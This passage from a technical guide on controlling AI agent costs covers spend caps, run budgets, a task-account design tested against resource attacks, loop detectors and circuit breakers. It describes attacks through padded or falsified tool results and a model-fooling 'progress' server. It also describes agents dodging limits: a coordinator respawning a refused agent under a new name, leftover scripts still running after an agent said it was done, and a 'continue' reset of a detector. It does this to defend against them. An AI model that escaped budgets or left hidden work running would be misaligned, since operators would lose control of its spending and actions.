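Google Cloud has a separate cap that also covers some services other than models. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap applies to one service in one project, so an agent that runs on Cloud Run and calls Gemini needs two. Requests already in progress when the cap takes effect run to completion, and the customer pays for them. If an operator lifts the cap to restore service, it does not trigger again that month unless the operator also raises the amount, so a loop that nobody has fixed can keep spending.

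When an account reaches its tier's cap, Anthropic returns the same error type as for an ordinary rate limit, which may clear within seconds. The cap lasts until the next month, so a program that retries every rate-limit error can keep failing for days. The cap has its own error code, and programs should not retry after receiving it.

Prepaid credit can act as a cap too. When a Gemini account's credit runs out, Google stops every key in every project on that account, though delays can push the balance below zero. Google recommends automatic top-ups to avoid the interruption, but they also remove the cap, as they did for Albergotti.

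### Caps per person

Companies have adopted personal caps mainly to control ordinary spending. According to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), Uber allows each employee $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, so someone who uses two can spend $3,000. Mint reports that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months.

Gurman reports in *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* that Apple cut the daily allowance for some engineers from $300 to $200 and planned to go as low as $100 for some teams. Some employees said few people had used the full $300. A cap that normal work rarely reaches saves little money, but it is a good safeguard against loops because it rarely interrupts that work.

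The size of the cap still matters, because Albergotti's loop cost a little over $100 on a bad day and a $200 daily cap would not have stopped it. PMG, a US media agency described in Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*, has a $50 cap, which would have stopped it. When people hit the cap more than once, PMG gives them a larger allowance or advice on choosing models. At another agency, Brainlabs, a department head looks at the person's work before raising the limit, which could also reveal that an agent has been repeating itself.

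Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes how a gateway, a program that passes a company's requests on to the model provider, can cap each developer's spending. The gateway looks up the developer's spending before each request and refuses the request if the developer is over the cap. An organisation-wide cap of $500 a month applies to each developer separately, so 200 developers can together spend $100,000 a month. If the gateway can't reach its spending records, it lets requests through unless operators have changed the default setting to block them.

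The gateway adds a request's cost to the total only after the response arrives, and Anthropic describes no step that reserves money before then. Suppose a developer has spent $99 of a $100 cap and 50 subagents each send a 100,000-token prompt at once. At $4 per million tokens, the prompts cost $20, which brings the developer's total for the day to about $119.

Personal caps don't suit agents that answer customers, because no employee's allowance covers the run.

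### One total for the whole run

To enforce a run budget, a program labels every model call with the run it belongs to and adds the call's cost to that run's total. Microsoft's TokenOps does this with code wrapped around the model client and the tools, without changing the agents' own code.

The first version had a fault that is easy to repeat by accident. A research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate processes, and each kept its own count of the run's spending, starting from zero. Each agent checked only its own count against the $2 budget, so together they could spend $4 without failing a check. Microsoft replaced the two counts with a shared ledger that all the agents read and update.

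TokenOps stops a run only as a last resort. When spending passes about 80% of the budget, its wrapper switches to a cheaper model, shortens the prompt and tells the agent to answer from the information it already has. If the next call could exceed the remaining budget, the wrapper lowers the output limit or halts the run. It also stores oversized tool results outside the conversation and gives the agent references to them.

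Microsoft compared runs with and without these controls in 27 trials. Average cost fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within their cap rose from 18 to 26. The second result isn't very informative, since the controls exist to keep runs under the cap. Microsoft doesn't report how many answers were correct, and an agent that moves to a cheaper model and answers early may well get more of them wrong.

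By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the shared total before each call and updates the shared total afterwards, so parallel processes can briefly rely on old figures. A strict check of the shared total avoids this but adds a network round trip to every call.

### Reserving before spending

Even an up-to-date total can fail to enforce a budget when agents work in parallel. Suppose a run has 100,000 tokens left and a coordinator starts five subagents at once, each of which may need 30,000. A program that only compares each request with the balance will approve all five, because no call has finished and the balance is still 100,000 each time. Together, the subagents can use 150,000 tokens.

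With reservation, the program subtracts each call's worst-case usage from the balance before sending it. The first three requests reduce the balance to 70,000, 40,000 and 10,000, and the program refuses the other two. The program has to compare and subtract in one uninterrupted step, or two requests could still read the same balance.

When a call finishes, the program records what the call actually used and returns the rest to the budget. If the three subagents use 12,000 tokens each, the balance goes back up to 64,000, which is enough for the two that were refused, so it is better to make them wait than to reject them.

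A call's worst-case cost is the cost of its prompt plus that of the maximum output the program allows. At the example prices, a call with a 5,000-token prompt and a 32,000-token maximum reserves 66 cents, though with a typical 500-token reply it would cost only 3 cents. A $2 budget would then admit only three calls at a time. With a maximum of 2,000 tokens, the reservation drops to 6 cents and 33 calls fit. Anthropic says a high output maximum has no downside for its rate limits, which count only the tokens a model writes, but a high maximum slows down a system that reserves the worst-case cost of each call.

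If a call times out and the program can't tell whether the provider completed it, the program should keep the reservation in place until it finds out, because the provider may still charge for the work.

### Dividing a budget among subagents

If subagents share one budget, one of them can use up what the others need. The coordinator can instead give each subagent its own budget. With 100,000 tokens, it might keep 25,000 for its final answer and give 25,000 to each of three subagents. If one finishes after using 9,000, the remaining 16,000 return to the coordinator for other work.

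A subagent that starts its own subagents has to share its 25,000 tokens with them. The whole tree can therefore never use more than 100,000 tokens, however deep it grows, whereas with turn limits the total number of turns allowed multiplies at every level.

Sub-budgets also limit how many levels deep agents can delegate. If each agent divided its whole budget equally among five subagents, the shares would be 20,000 tokens at the first level and 4,000 at the second. An agent with 5,000 tokens of instructions couldn't make a single call at the second level. A program should refuse to start a subagent whose share is too small to finish anything.

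The program should give each task one budget and count every retry against it. In the trip planner, the coordinator called a failing flight agent nine times. If each attempt had a new 25,000-token budget, the nine attempts could use 225,000 tokens.

A model can unintentionally get around a spending limit. After the program refuses to fund an agent, the coordinator may start another with the same instructions and a new name, such as "fare researcher". A program that tracks spending by agent name would fund the new agent. The program can prevent this only if the list of tasks is set before the run and the model can't add to it.

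### Task accounts in *Bounded Autonomy*

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a complete system on that principle and tested it against resource attacks. A trusted program called the Host holds the plan and the budget, and every model and tool call goes through a gateway inside it. The attacker can tamper with what the tools return but not with the Host.

Before the run, the Host loads a task graph, a fixed set of subtasks with arrows showing which have to finish first. For an airline customer who wants to change a flight and get a bag fee back, the subtasks might be to confirm the customer's identity, find the booking, change the flight and refund the fee. Each subtask has a list of permitted tools, a test for completion and a token account. The agent can plan freely within a subtask, but it can't edit the graph.

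The agent can't declare a subtask finished either. The Host checks the business's own records, for example to see whether the refund exists, and only then unlocks the next subtask. It then replaces the old conversation with a short set of facts, selected by fixed rules without a model call. The agent no longer rereads all the earlier tool output, which limits both the conversation's ordinary growth and the effect of any padding an attacker inserted.

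#### Calculating the budgets

Chen and colleagues set the budgets from normal runs. For each subtask in those runs, they calculate the smallest balance that would have let it finish, which is the highest value over all its calls of:

tokens already spent + length of the next prompt + maximum output

Suppose a subtask made three calls that used 6,000, 7,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the third prompt was 7,500 tokens long. With a maximum output of 16,000, the account needed 13,000 + 7,500 + 16,000 = 36,500 tokens before the third call, although the subtask used only 21,000 in total.

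For each training task, they keep the highest figure among its subtasks, then choose a baseline that covers 95% of tasks. To test the baseline on tasks not used to set it, they split the tasks into five groups, estimate from four and measure how far the needs in the fifth differ from the estimate. They add a margin taken from the upper end of those differences. Each subtask receives either the baseline with this margin or the worst case of its first call, whichever is larger, increased by 2%. Easy subtasks get as much as hard ones unless their first call is unusually large, so an attacker who disrupts a simple lookup can waste a fair amount of budget.

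With the published settings, the calculation needs at least 19 training tasks, but one of the five test areas had only three. It also treats an incomplete training task as needing an unlimited budget, so it fails if more than a few tasks are incomplete. In the banking area, agents without budgets failed over half of their test tasks. It is unclear how Chen and colleagues obtained usable budgets in those areas.

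#### The ledger and the recovery pool

Every subtask receives its budget once. A retry, a restart, a new plan or a renamed agent draws on that same budget. If the run doesn't have enough unallocated tokens for a full grant, the Host stops ordinary work instead of granting a smaller budget.

The table follows a run with an illustrative cap of one million tokens. Figures are in thousands of tokens. The Host reserves 10% of the cap for recovery at the start.

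| Event | Spent | Reserved | Subtask's account | Unallocated | Recovery pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run begins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| Subtask receives 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 820 | 100 |
| Gateway reserves 25 for a call | 0 | 25 | 55 | 820 | 100 |
| The call uses 8 | 8 | 0 | 72 | 820 | 100 |
| Subtask finishes after using 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 870 | 100 |

Every row adds up to 1,000, so tokens can move between columns but no new ones can be added. The gateway stops the run if a call uses more tokens than were reserved for it, since the accounts would no longer be reliable. It also limits each run to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes.

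If a subtask uses up its budget, repeats an error or meets a temporary fault, the Host freezes it and may use the pool to try to recover it. A run gets at most three recovery attempts, and nothing refills the pool. The Host first checks whether an interrupted action went through, so that the agent doesn't issue a second refund. It then gives the agent a fresh conversation built from verified records, without the text that the gateway had withheld.

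### What the tests found

Chen and colleagues used τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated user and uses tools. They used 354 tasks to set budgets, 88 to choose settings and 127 for testing. The comparison agent had the same task graph but no budgets, gateway enforcement or recovery, so the test separates the effect of these controls from the effect of the plan.

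Without an attack, the controls had almost no effect on task success or token use. On the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents solved 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task. The table shows the heaviest version of each attack on the same model.

| Attack | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with *Bounded Autonomy* | Reduction | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool result padded with 512 KiB of text | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | Not stated | 3 points lower |
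| Extra 128 KiB messages after up to four tool calls | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% | 43% |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% | 48% |

The reductions differ widely because the attacks increased token use by very different amounts. With budgets, a task used between 15% and 18% more tokens than normal under all three attacks. Without budgets, it used about five times the normal amount under the padded result but only 22% more under the false errors, so budgets could save little in the second case.

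In the heaviest context attack, the budgets saved tokens partly because more tasks failed. Average use divided by the success rate was about 482,000 tokens per solved task without budgets and 495,000 with them, so budgets would not have lowered an operator's cost for the same results. Under the false errors, the same calculation gives 508,000 without budgets and 432,000 with them, a saving of 15%.

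Results were similar with a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its use fell by about 74% under the padded result, 14% under the context attack and 8% under the errors. Its success rate was lower than the comparison agent's at the heaviest level of the context and error attacks.

Recovery made the largest difference to whether tasks succeeded. These figures average all levels of each attack on Qwen.

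| Attack | Success without recovery | Success with recovery | Gain | Share of recovery pool used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context attack | 21% | 58% | 37 points | 39% |
| Padded tool result | 23% | 64% | 41 points | 19% |
| False errors | 31% | 55% | 24 points | 32% |

Without recovery, *Bounded Autonomy* would have solved fewer than a third of the tasks. An attacker who can exhaust a strict budget causes a denial of service instead of a large bill. Operators who add hard limits should therefore plan what happens after a stop. The runs used only a small share of the pool, which suggests that recovery can use little of the budget.

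Chen and colleagues didn't test the other parts separately. A cap on the size of tool results might have produced much of the saving on the padded result, since the comparison agent had to reread all 512 KiB of it, or roughly 130,000 tokens. They also didn't compare the system with a plain run budget, which would be far easier to build.

#### Where it would not apply

The design needs a task graph written in advance, so it fits refunds and bookings better than open-ended research. It also needs business records that can confirm each step. Nobody could write a completion test for "research this market thoroughly", the kind of goal that tends to cause loops. The budgets are specific to one model and one set of tasks, so changing the model means collecting normal runs again.

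All the guarantees depend on every model call going through the gateway. If an agent has its own key, or can start a script that calls a model directly, the ledger doesn't record that spending. *Bounded Autonomy* also assumes that the provider enforces the output maximum and reports usage accurately.

The error test was a mild simulation of a loop because the attack injected at most four errors per task, after which the tools worked again. A tool that fails forever would better test a budget that retries can't renew, and the saving would probably be much larger than 5.1%.

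The agents in the experiments also didn't delegate freely to one another. In a system like the trip planner, the flight agent's helpers would have to draw on the account for finding flights, which the design allows in principle. But the tests don't show whether an agent would divide a fixed account sensibly among its helpers.

### Token and money caps in current tools

Many agent frameworks limit the number of steps, and separate gateways limit spending. In Microsoft's comparison of the main tools, most budgets apply to a key, a user or a team.

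| Tool | What its cap applies to | Does it cover a whole run? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Project or user | Only if every call in the run uses the same team's key |
| Portkey | Key, workspace or provider | Not by itself |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | User, team, application, model or provider | Not by itself |
| TokenOps | Run, type of agent or group of users | Yes, for calls that go through its wrapper |
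| Claude Agent SDK | Run | Yes, subagents share the parent's spending budget |
| Amazon Bedrock, according to Torii | Run | Only for work on Bedrock |
| LangGraph and CrewAI | Steps or iterations | No money cap in these settings |

Microsoft has an interest in showing that TokenOps fills a gap. Its own reference list describes LiteLLM's documentation as covering spending reservations and budgets for agent sessions, so LiteLLM may do more than the comparison suggests.

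Torii points out that a provider's cap covers only that provider's services, so Amazon can't count what the same agent spends on Gemini. A company that uses several providers has to track its total spending itself. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the shared counter from the trip planner can do this if it reserves money before each call instead of adding one to its count.

### Telling the model what is left

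A program can also include the remaining budget in the prompt so that the agent can plan its work to fit. The figure has to come from the ledger, because models' own estimates are unreliable.

TokenOps sends such a message at 80% of the budget, but it also switches to a cheaper model at that point, so its results don't show the effect of the message alone. Microsoft also cites budget forcing (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025), in which an external program sets the length of a model's reasoning. This controls spending whether or not the model responds to a budget.

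A budget warning may help an agent finish with a partial answer before the money runs out. It may also make the agent skip a necessary check or spend budget it would otherwise have left unused. An operator can test this by running the same tasks under the same hard budget, with and without the warning, and comparing the spending and the number of correct answers. The hard budget has to stay in place either way, since an agent that has read a malicious tool result may ignore the warning.

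## Detecting stalled runs and stopping them

A run can be stuck in a loop while still within its budget. Operators set budgets high enough for the hardest legitimate task, so an easy task that goes wrong can waste a lot of money before it reaches the limit. At the prompt sizes and prices of the trip-planner example, $2 pays for 32 turns. If an agent keeps using a revoked password to look up an order, anyone reading the log would see the problem by the third attempt, when the run has cost about 10 cents, but the budget allows 29 more attempts.

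Turn limits are just as imprecise. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that kept trying to read a file that didn't exist. The iteration caps were too coarse to catch this, so the developers added a loop detector.

A run has stalled when further turns bring the task no closer to completion. A program can't observe this directly, but it can check for signs of it.

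### Signs that a run has stalled

The first checks below need only a log of tool calls, while the last needs extra model calls. Each check misses some loops that another catches, so operators usually need several.

#### Identical calls

The program computes a fingerprint, a short code derived from the tool's name and inputs, for every tool call and compares it with recent fingerprints. The coding agent's detector keeps the last 20 fingerprints and catches a stuck agent within three repetitions.

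*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that detects a loop when any fingerprint appears twice within a set window. That is too strict for most work, because an agent that reads a file, edits it and reads it again would trigger it. The guide also describes a version that waits for a chosen number of repeats, which makes such false alarms less likely.

The rule fails when any input changes, even just a timestamp or page number. It also fails on long cycles. If an agent repeats a cycle of ten different calls, a window of 20 never holds more than two copies of the same call.

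#### Repeated errors

This rule counts failures by tool and type of error, regardless of the inputs. It would catch the trip planner's flight agent, which tried a different date each time. Three failures in a row is a reasonable threshold for errors that might go away on their own, but one is enough for a revoked password.

A limit of three is mostly a convention. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Reichmann, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied loops in which a model repairs code until it passes its checks, and noted that most earlier work used fixed, often arbitrary limits.

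This rule fails when a tool reports failure as success, for example by returning an empty list of flights after a failed search. It also fails against the malicious server in *Beyond Max Tokens*, which reports progress at every step. An occasional success resets a count of consecutive failures, so it is better to count failures among the last ten calls.

#### No change in outside state

The program can check records that show whether the task has advanced, such as an order's status or the number of passing tests, and stop the run if nothing has changed for a set number of turns. Chen and colleagues include such a check in *Bounded Autonomy* but give no thresholds for it. An operator can choose a threshold using logs of past runs. If successful runs never went more than eight turns without a change, a limit of 12 turns leaves some margin for slower runs.

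A research agent may legitimately read for 50 turns before it writes anything, so its progress needs another measure, such as the number of new sources it has found. Loops that produce output are harder to detect. The agent that summarises its own summaries creates a new file on every pass, and a writer that alternates between two drafts changes the document every time. Comparing each draft with all earlier ones, and counting a return to an old version as no change, would detect the alternating drafts.

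#### Similar successive messages

Agents in conversation may make no tool calls, so the program has to compare their messages. The simplest measure is the share of words that two messages have in common, but it can score a useful new message as more repetitive than a redundant one. "Thank you for confirming delivery on Tuesday" and "We appreciate the confirmation of Tuesday's delivery" share two of 12 different words, or 17%, although the second adds nothing useful. "Parcel 4417 has left the Leeds warehouse" and the same sentence about parcel 4418 share six of eight, or 75%, although the second reports on a different parcel.

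Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, would place the two thank-you messages close together, but also the two parcel messages. There is no established similarity threshold. An operator can score the similarity of message pairs from conversations that ended well, set the threshold above nearly all of those scores, and require several similar messages in a row before treating a run as stalled.

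The rule fails when agents keep adding new material. Ash and Flux spent their relay designing a coordination protocol, so their messages probably differed in content as well as wording.

#### Spending rate

*Persistent Billable State* (2026) studies attacks in which a tool returns text that the agent rereads on every later call, adding to the bill each time. It tests a rule that stops runs based on how fast the prompt grows. At its middle setting, the rule stops a run if a prompt is more than 10,000 tokens longer than the previous one, or if the increase is more than 2,000 tokens and more than three times the length of the first prompt.

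Together with limits on tokens, tool calls and money, this growth rule stopped all 41 recorded attacks at each of three levels of strictness. A slightly adjusted version of the rule stopped them at turn 2.3 on average, while a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens stopped them at turn 4.7.

These thresholds would not suit every system. A 25,000-token documentation page would trigger the growth rule immediately, while the buyer's and supplier's agents would never trigger it because they add only 500 tokens per message. The middle setting also ends a run once it has cost 10 cents, and the trip planner's agents exceed that on their fourth turn.

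A rule based on spending per minute also misses slow loops. It would have caught the accounting agent that spent about $50,000 in under an hour, but not two agents that reply to each other every ten minutes.

#### A judge model

A judge model like those that end group conversations can also read the goal and recent history and decide whether a run is making progress. If it reads 10,000 tokens every ten turns, each check costs about 4 cents, roughly a tenth of what the ten turns cost. A single verdict may be wrong, so it is better to stop the run only after two negative verdicts in a row.

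A judge model can be fooled by the same text that fooled the agent. Lee and colleagues built tools that lead an agent through sensible-looking stages of analysis and checking, and a judge that reads only a few of those stages may conclude that the work is good. Microsoft uses only fixed rules, not judge models, in the part of TokenOps that halts runs. A sensible division is to let a judge alert a person or pause a run, and to leave hard stops to fixed rules.

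*BAGEN* (2026) tests a version that takes less compute, in which the agent estimates at each turn whether it can still finish, and the program stops the run if it estimates that it can't. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on runs that would have failed, depending on the model, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The study found that models tend to predict failure late and overestimate their chances of finishing, so this method can't be the only safeguard.

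### One rule, three runs

Suppose the shop's program stops a run when an agent makes the same call with the same inputs for the third time. The three runs below are all within a $2 budget when the program applies this rule.

In the first run, the order-lookup tool has a revoked password. The agent sends the same request three times before the program stops the run, which costs about 10 cents. If a 22-turn limit had been the only safeguard, the run could have cost $1.12.

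In the second, the shop's purchasing agent has agreed on a delivery date with a supplier's agent, and the two are now thanking each other. The purchasing agent sends messages through a tool that takes the message text as an input. It words each message differently, so no two calls match and the rule never triggers.

In the third case, an agent has asked the warehouse for a stock count that takes nine minutes. It checks every two minutes with the same request and gets the same answer, "still counting". The program stops the agent at the third check, four minutes in, although the sixth check would have returned the finished count.

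| Rule | Revoked password | Exchange of thanks | Stock count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical calls | Stops at call 3 | Never triggers | Wrongly stops after 4 minutes |
| Three identical calls with identical results | Stops at call 3 | Never triggers | Wrongly stops after 4 minutes |
| 12 turns with no change in business records | Stops at turn 12 | Stops at message 12 | Lets it finish |

Comparing results as well would avoid stopping the stock count only if the warehouse reported its progress, such as "40% done". The rule about business records handles all three runs correctly, but it lets the two loops spend about 49 cents each and would wrongly stop a count that took an hour. The shop could use both rules and exempt the stock-count tool from the first.

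An even better option is for the shop to have a tool do the waiting instead of the model. The tool checks every two minutes and returns when the count is finished or after 30 minutes, so the agent needs to call it only once.

### Circuit breakers

In software engineering, a circuit breaker sits between a program and a service it depends on. While the breaker is closed, requests go through and it counts failures. If there are too many, say five in a minute, it opens and rejects every request immediately, so the failing service has time to recover. After a set wait, it becomes half-open and lets a test request through. If that request succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens for another wait.

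A conventional program that receives a rejection usually returns an error and stops. A model receives the rejection as another tool result and generates another step, which may be a different tool call, a shell command or a new subagent. Each rejection therefore leads to at least one more turn, and blocking one tool may lead the agent to use another that consumes more resources.

The half-open state also needs to change. One successful request is good evidence that a service has recovered, but one sensible-looking turn is little evidence that an agent has stopped looping, because every turn in a loop can look sensible. Agent systems therefore need one breaker for each service and another for each run.

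| State | Breaker on a service | Breaker on a run |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Requests go through, and the program counts failures | Turns continue, and the program checks for signs of a stall |
| Open | The program hides the tool from every agent | The program refuses all model and tool calls, including those of subagents |
| Half-open | The program sends a fixed test request, with no model involved | The run continues on a small allowance after something relevant has changed |

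In the trip planner, failing flight searches led to 100 model calls, which cost $3.90. If a service breaker opened after five failed searches and hid both the search tool and the flight agent, the run would take eight model calls and cost about 27 cents. The coordinator would make one call, the flight agent five to search and one to report that the service is down, and the coordinator one more to write its answer. All copies of the flight agent have to share the failure count, or a new copy would start from zero.

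When the breaker for a run trips, TokenOps refuses every later call in that run until an operator resumes it. Halting a legitimate run causes the kind of outage the control is meant to prevent, so when an agent keeps repeating the same action and getting the same result, TokenOps first adds a correction to the prompt and halts the run only if the repetition continues.

A corrective message can be enough to stop a loop. *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetic-data pipelines with open models, detects repeated tool calls and tells the model to write its summary. This message appeared 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop 12 times. In the other two cases, the agent continued until it reached its cap on calls, so a hard limit is still needed.

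### Detectors in current tools

OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* described the most detailed set of rules in July 2026. The main detector, which is off by default, warns after ten repeats of a call and blocks after 20 if the results are also identical. Separate rules cover polling and agents that alternate between two calls, and a final breaker triggers at 30. The comparison ignores details that change every time, such as process numbers and message IDs.

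An agent with the example prompts would already have cost about 98 cents after 20 turns. OpenClaw says the most capable models rarely need the detector, but Albergotti's loop shows that a commercial coding agent can get stuck too.

A second guard is on unless the user explicitly switches detection off. After the program shortens an overlong history and retries, this guard checks the first few calls and ends the run if the agent makes the same call three times with the same result.

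OpenClaw counts repeats within a single run where it can, so that a new run doesn't inherit an old count. This avoids some false alarms but misses a loop spread over many runs. An agent that makes the same failing call twice in each half-hourly check-in makes 96 a day, but its count never exceeds two. Shortening the call history, a suggested fix for false alarms, can create another gap. A history of 15 calls presumably can't hold the 20 repeats needed to trigger a block, so the user should lower the thresholds as well.

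Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has loop detection on by default. Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* listed no limit on turns per session in August 2026, so the detector matters more than it would in an agent with a turn limit. According to a comment in *loop guard.rs*, a source file from another agent, Gemini CLI's threshold is five identical calls in a row. A single different call would reset such a count.

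Smaller tools use similar rules with lower thresholds. Calute, an agent framework, warns after three identical calls and treats five as critical. An example in the documentation of PraisonAI, another framework, warns after five and blocks after ten. The tool described in *loop detection* blocks a call after three identical ones within 30 seconds, so it would not block the two-minute stock check.

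| Tool | Identical calls before a warning | Before a block | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, July 2026 | 10 | 20, if the results match | No |
| Gemini CLI, August 2026 | Not stated | 5 in a row, according to *loop guard.rs* | Yes |
| Calute | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| PraisonAI, example settings | 5 | 10 | Not stated |
| *loop detection* | None stated | 3 within 30 seconds | Not stated |

### How often detectors stop good runs

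None of these built-in detectors seems to have a known false-stop rate. Microsoft expects to measure how accurately TokenOps halts runs but has not reported a figure.

Users of Cursor, an AI code editor, have reported false stops. In the forum thread *Too aggressive loop detection*, one user said the detector interrupted an agent that was trying to click a button off the edge of the page. Another couldn't test a set of tools because several calls in a row triggered the detector, even when the calls were to different tools. A reply called it a known issue.

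In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, the detector apparently mistook a long row of zeros in a valid internet address for a loop. We can't estimate the false positive rate from these reports, because people whose runs finish normally don't post about them.

A user in the first thread found that typing "continue" seemed to reset Cursor's counter. This is convenient for someone who is watching, but a script that typed "continue" automatically would remove the protection.

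Two studies measured false stops, though for other kinds of rules. In *Persistent Billable State*, the growth rule triggered in 2 of 1,050 harmless runs (0.19%). In *BAGEN*, the false-stop rate was 6.6% with GPT-5.2 and 2.2% with Claude Opus. The model that saved the most tokens also stopped the most good runs.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters when loops are rare. Suppose a shop has 1,000 runs a day and five of them loop. A detector that wrongly stops 0.19% of good runs would stop about two of them a day. At 2%, it would stop about 20, four times the number of real loops. The shop should use the detector to send warnings or pause runs, and leave hard stops to a rule with fewer false alarms.

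### What to do when the breaker trips

The program should first block new calls for the whole run, including its subagents. It can do this by setting a flag that the gateway checks before every model and tool call. Calls already in progress may still finish and cost money, so the program has to keep their budget reservations open.

The next step is to stop any work that outlives the agent. Ash's two scripts kept running after it had reported that the job was done, and a halted run may leave similar scripts, scheduled jobs or queued messages. The program can find these only if it recorded the run's ID when it started them. It also helps to give each run its own temporary key for the model and the tools, because cancelling the key stops anything the program failed to list from making further paid calls.

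The program then has to find out which of the agent's actions took effect. Suppose a refund request timed out just before the halt. Chen and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- The payment records show no refund, so a resumed run may try again with its original permissions.
- The records show a refund, so the program keeps it and doesn't repeat it.
- The records are unclear, so nobody retries until they can establish what happened.

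Partial work is worth saving. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends telling the user what the agent finished, why it stopped and what might help, and saving enough to resume later. A short list of established facts is usually better to save than the full transcript. In *Persistent Billable State*, agents given compressed facts solved 10 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results with one model provider and 11 of 12 with another. Agents whose earlier results had been deleted solved two of 12 with each provider.

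Someone also has to be told that the run was stopped. A useful alert includes the rule that triggered, the cost so far, any action whose outcome is unclear, and the last few calls or messages in full. A person who sees only a message count can easily stop an ordinary conversation, as the researcher who shut Flux down did.

A stopped run should resume only if something relevant has changed, such as a new password, a repaired service or an answer from the customer. A model's statement that it will try a different approach isn't enough. Chen and colleagues apply this rule to repeated errors of the same kind, and their program ends a run if the run's tools or model don't match the approved configuration. Even then, resuming often fails. Their recovery attempts completed 81% of the interrupted subtasks after a padded tool result, 77% after the context attack and 59% after false timeout errors.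 Recovery needs a separate, fixed budget, like their recovery pool, or an attacker could trigger stops to get more money for the run.

### Tripping the breaker on purpose

An attacker can exploit any rule that stops runs by triggering it deliberately. Three false errors may be enough, or one long web page if the program uses the growth rule. *Bounded Autonomy* had low success rates without its recovery step, which suggests that the threat is real.

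How much an attacker gains from a breaker depends on what it halts and what can trip it. Someone who controls a tool the task needs can already make the task fail by returning nothing useful. A breaker that halts only that run gives them little extra power, and it saves the money the agent would have spent on retries. The attacker gains more if something harmless can trip the breaker, such as a long page the task didn't need. Dropping that page and continuing is better than halting the run.

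A breaker that covers everyone is much more dangerous. Suppose the shop's order lookup shuts off for all customers for ten minutes after five failures, and requests with invalid order numbers count as failures. One person could keep it shut off all day with 720 bad requests.

The shop can prevent this by counting each customer's failures separately, so that the attacker blocks only their own access. It still needs a shared breaker for real outages, but this breaker should ignore errors caused by bad input and open only after requests from several customers fail. Its half-open test should be a fixed request from the shop's own program, so that the attacker can't make it fail.

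Separate counts for each account don't stop someone who opens hundreds of accounts and lets each one spend a little before it is cut off. Only a limit on total spending covers that, and an attacker can deliberately use up that limit too. The shop can reduce the damage by reserving part of its daily allowance for customers with earlier orders and letting new accounts compete for the rest. When the new accounts' share runs out, new customers can still get a fixed reply with a phone number, which needs no model call.
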